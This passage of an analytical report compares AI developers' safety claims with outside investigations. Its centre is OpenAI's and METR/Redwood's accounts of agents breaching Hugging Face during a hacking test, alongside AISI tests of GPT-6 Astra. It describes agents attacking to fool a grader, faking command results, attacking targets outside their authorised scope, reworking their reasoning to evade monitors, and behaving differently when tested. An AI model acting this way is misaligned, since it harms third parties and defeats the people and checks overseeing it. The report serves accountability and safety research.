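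In California, outsiders cannot check whether developers' summaries of internal risks are thorough, or even whether they arrive on time. The annual incident report will give aggregate information, but it will not show which events a company decided not to report. In Europe, outsiders cannot compare a full model report with the published summary, or judge how completely a company has answered the AI Office's questions. Investigations may also be secret, so the absence of a fine is poor evidence that a company has complied.

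Some of this would change if regulators published simple counts, such as how many reports each company filed and how many were late. These counts would not expose anyone's secrets. The AI Office could also compare the full model reports it holds with the system cards and work out how often an unfavourable result appears in the reports but not in the cards. Turner and colleagues made a similar comparison for antidepressants, using the FDA's records and medical journals.

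## AI developers' safety claims checked by outsiders

A safety filing can cover everything the law requires and still be wrong. One way to check it is to compare it with an outsider's study of the same model or incident. Few such pairs are public, and in most of them the developer controlled much of what the outsider could see.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face breach

The most detailed pair of company and outside reports covers the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when hundreds of its agents joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released their joint findings the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

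| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the evidence dates from 7 July onwards |
| Subject | The breach, its causes, the company's response and its plans | How the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems and training records | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from OpenAI, and talks with nine of its researchers |
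| Why the agents attacked | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No attempt that OpenAI saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use | About 7% of transcripts contained faked results, all apparently small trials |
| Attempts to deceive people | Little evidence | Rare and weak examples |
| Admitted gaps | Early signals could have prompted a faster response | Some activity was missing, and AI did most of the reading |

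Both reports attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. They also agree that impossible tasks contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own runs, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI and METR differ on the motive for the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Fortune (2026) had described the attack the same way in July. METR found that the agents could already generate the answers more than two days before the attack. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer, and that they attacked mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

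The difference matters for prevention because a developer can deal with a search for answers by hiding them better, while agents that try to deceive a grader are a harder problem, since safety tests also depend on graders. The accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI also described attempts to trick the graders, and its report covers earlier months in which agents were looking for missing files. But someone who read only OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack would probably accept the milder account, that the agents were searching for answers.

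The apparent conflict between OpenAI and METR over tampering may be a matter of wording. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made one of its own commands appear to return a false result, but none in which an agent had rewritten an earlier entry. OpenAI may have meant only that nobody altered the logs. But an unaltered log can still contain a false result, so OpenAI's statement is more reassuring than METR's evidence justifies.

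In some respects, OpenAI's own report is the more damaging one. It disclosed that an internal team had noticed agents communicating and getting onto the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. METR and Redwood could not have assessed how OpenAI handled them, because the company's safeguards and its own investigation were outside their remit.

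Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR's report partly fills this gap by describing instructions that told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

### What the investigators could see

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning on the first visit, and about 200 more later. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion.

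The investigators also had the messages the agents sent one another, so they could test how complete the transcripts were. They picked messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could understand. With these added, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them. They discovered only on this last visit that agents had faked results in some of the transcripts.

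A regulator who receives studies chosen by a company can rarely run such a check. On 3 August the investigators asked OpenAI for a broader set of data but offered to publish without it, with a warning about the gaps. OpenAI at first preferred that option, but it deserves credit for later supplying more data. Without that data, the investigators' report would have missed the faked results.

The investigators did not have time to read all of even the fuller set of transcripts, many of which ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. They therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied to the investigators but could not rule it out.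 According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

Several of OpenAI's most reassuring claims were also outside the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation. For example, OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to attack other systems during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That may be true, but the investigators did not test it.

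### Whether GPT-6 Astra stays in bounds

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". On 28 September, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a result that seems to contradict this.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, Sol and the older GPT-5.5 on security tasks in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked targets they had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

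OpenAI based its claim on different tests. In one, it simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its own staff give the model, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model could easily behave better than its predecessor on ordinary coding but worse when someone asks it to hack. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

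Skill may also explain part of the increase. A weaker model might start an attack and fail to finish it, which would keep its rate of completed attacks low. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Some details of the test favour Astra. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, whereas a human supervisor might have refused. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the behaviour fell substantially, but did not disappear, once AISI specified that anything not listed was out of scope. AISI's main reservation about its results is that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

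The two findings can therefore both be correct, but OpenAI's overview made a general claim about scope without mentioning AISI's exception. The exception does not seem to have been secret, since *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a discussion of the launch by the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists it among the third-party results. It also lists a test in which Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol.

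OpenAI also qualified its claims later. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded its account of the limitations on 9 September, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Comparisons between a card and an outside test can therefore depend on which version of the card is used.

### Where the two sides agree

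The outside evidence supports OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability. The company had rated the model "Critical", the highest level on its cybersecurity scale. AISI later tested it on a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

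Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. Sol failed every time. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is therefore weak evidence that they could have got in from outside, but it does show a large advance on Sol.

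OpenAI and UK AISI also agree about an incident in AISI's own testing. AISI found that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test in ten of 122 runs. It identified 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI publicly acknowledged Sol's part.

Some outside findings are favourable. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. However, two of the models, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and another Claude model, often refused to engage with the work, and a refusal gives little evidence about how a model would behave if it accepted.

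OpenAI has also published unfavorable findings about its models without an outsider forcing it to. For reasoning of a certain length, Astra altered its written reasoning on request in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. That makes the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring the model. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the next version showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. This weakens tests by both developers and outsiders, since a model that behaves well only when tested could pass them.

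### One model, several scores

Developers and outsiders can report very different numbers without either being wrong. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra when it came out, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in memory. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the higher score. The higher score is relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's software, but the lower one is the fair basis for comparing Astra with a rival.

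METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. Sol's was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

The highest of the three estimates for this model is more than 20 times the lowest. METR has few very long tasks, so reclassifying a modest number of attempts can change the estimate a lot, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants the work done properly, but someone worried about what a model could achieve by breaking the rules has reason to look at the higher figures, despite their unreliability.

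Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. AISI includes any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, by this definition, Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests, and that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes.

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publicise the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It found that the site let some developers test unreleased versions privately, and that Meta tested 27 of them before launching Llama 4.

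If all 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by about ten points, the top one would score around 20 points above its true level by luck alone. Some versions will also be better than others, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any developer could test as many versions as it liked and that its rankings listed only models the public could use. If the released version keeps collecting new votes, luck should affect its score much less over time. But in April 2025 Meta had advertised a high ranking for an experimental Llama 4 model that differed from the one it released, and the released model ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena then tightened its rules. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, so both the critics and the platform had an interest in the dispute.

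Chatbot Arena measures people's preferences rather than safety, but private testing would create the same opportunity with a safety score. Outsiders would be less likely to notice because the public does not vote on safety tests.

### How long outsiders wait

Outsiders cannot check an incident that nobody has disclosed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. The public learned of it later that month, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the breach.

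The government therefore learned of the access 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August the company found out, and at least ten weeks after it happened. Throughout that time, anyone comparing OpenAI's public statements with the outside evidence would have found no conflict.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack much faster. It linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. Detection was slower, since the attack had ended a week earlier. Hugging Face had already made the breach public on 16 July and was investigating who was responsible, so OpenAI had less to gain from waiting. Two incidents are too few to show that this explains the faster disclosure, and a company may reasonably need some time to confirm what its agents did.

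Outside findings can also come late. AISI tested Astra before its release but published its detailed results 25 days after the release. By then, many customers had already had to decide whether to use the model.

### How independent the outsiders are

METR was close to independent by the usual financial test. It took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation. It accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, but used it to analyse the transcripts.

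OpenAI influenced the investigation mostly through its scope. The company set the dates it would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of them, on whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair and its answer was well supported, but it also drew attention to a test that outsiders had designed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report had contained over 100. METR could tell readers if a redaction had removed something important to its conclusions, and stated that the text notes every such redaction. This safeguard is useful, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

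METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in again, and it was unusually frank in acknowledging that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. This pressure gives evaluators a reason to be gentle, yet there would be no payment to report on a disclosure form.

Government testers also depend on developers for access. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the American institute's early access to models in 2024 rested on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that dislikes a published result can give less access next time. AISI's findings on Astra show that an evaluator with early access can still publish results that are awkward for the developer, although they do not show whether it withheld anything.

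OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped check its findings and advised its lawyers. The chromium industry's consultants had also worked through lawyers. OpenAI's arrangement is a normal precaution after a breach, but it makes CrowdStrike's support weaker evidence than a published report would be.

Hugging Face was in a different position because it had its own records. It published an account of the attack on 29 July, which Forlini found more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. As the victim, it had an interest in how people saw the breach, but it did not need OpenAI's permission to examine the evidence. But it could not see the agents' reasoning, so outsiders could study the agents' motives only if OpenAI gave them access.

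### Why these cases do not give a rate

These cases are a poor sample for estimating a rate of bias from how often the developer and the outsider disagreed. Some are public because something went wrong, and others because a developer invited an evaluator. Nobody knows how many claims outsiders checked and confirmed without anyone reporting it, or how many false claims went unchecked.

Also, most of the cases concern OpenAI, and several concern the same two models, so they are not separate tests of how AI developers behave. OpenAI may appear so often partly because it had a very public incident and then published a lot about it, which gave outsiders more to contradict than they would have had from a company that disclosed less.

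Deciding what counts as disagreement is also hard. The reports on Hugging Face agree about which models were involved but differ about why the models attacked. OpenAI and AISI tested Astra on different tasks. The Cochrane review of drug trials had far more studies to work with, and they were easier to compare.

Even a perfect sample of this size would give a very imprecise estimate. If five developers' claims were chosen at random and outsiders contradicted two, the true rate of contradiction could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.
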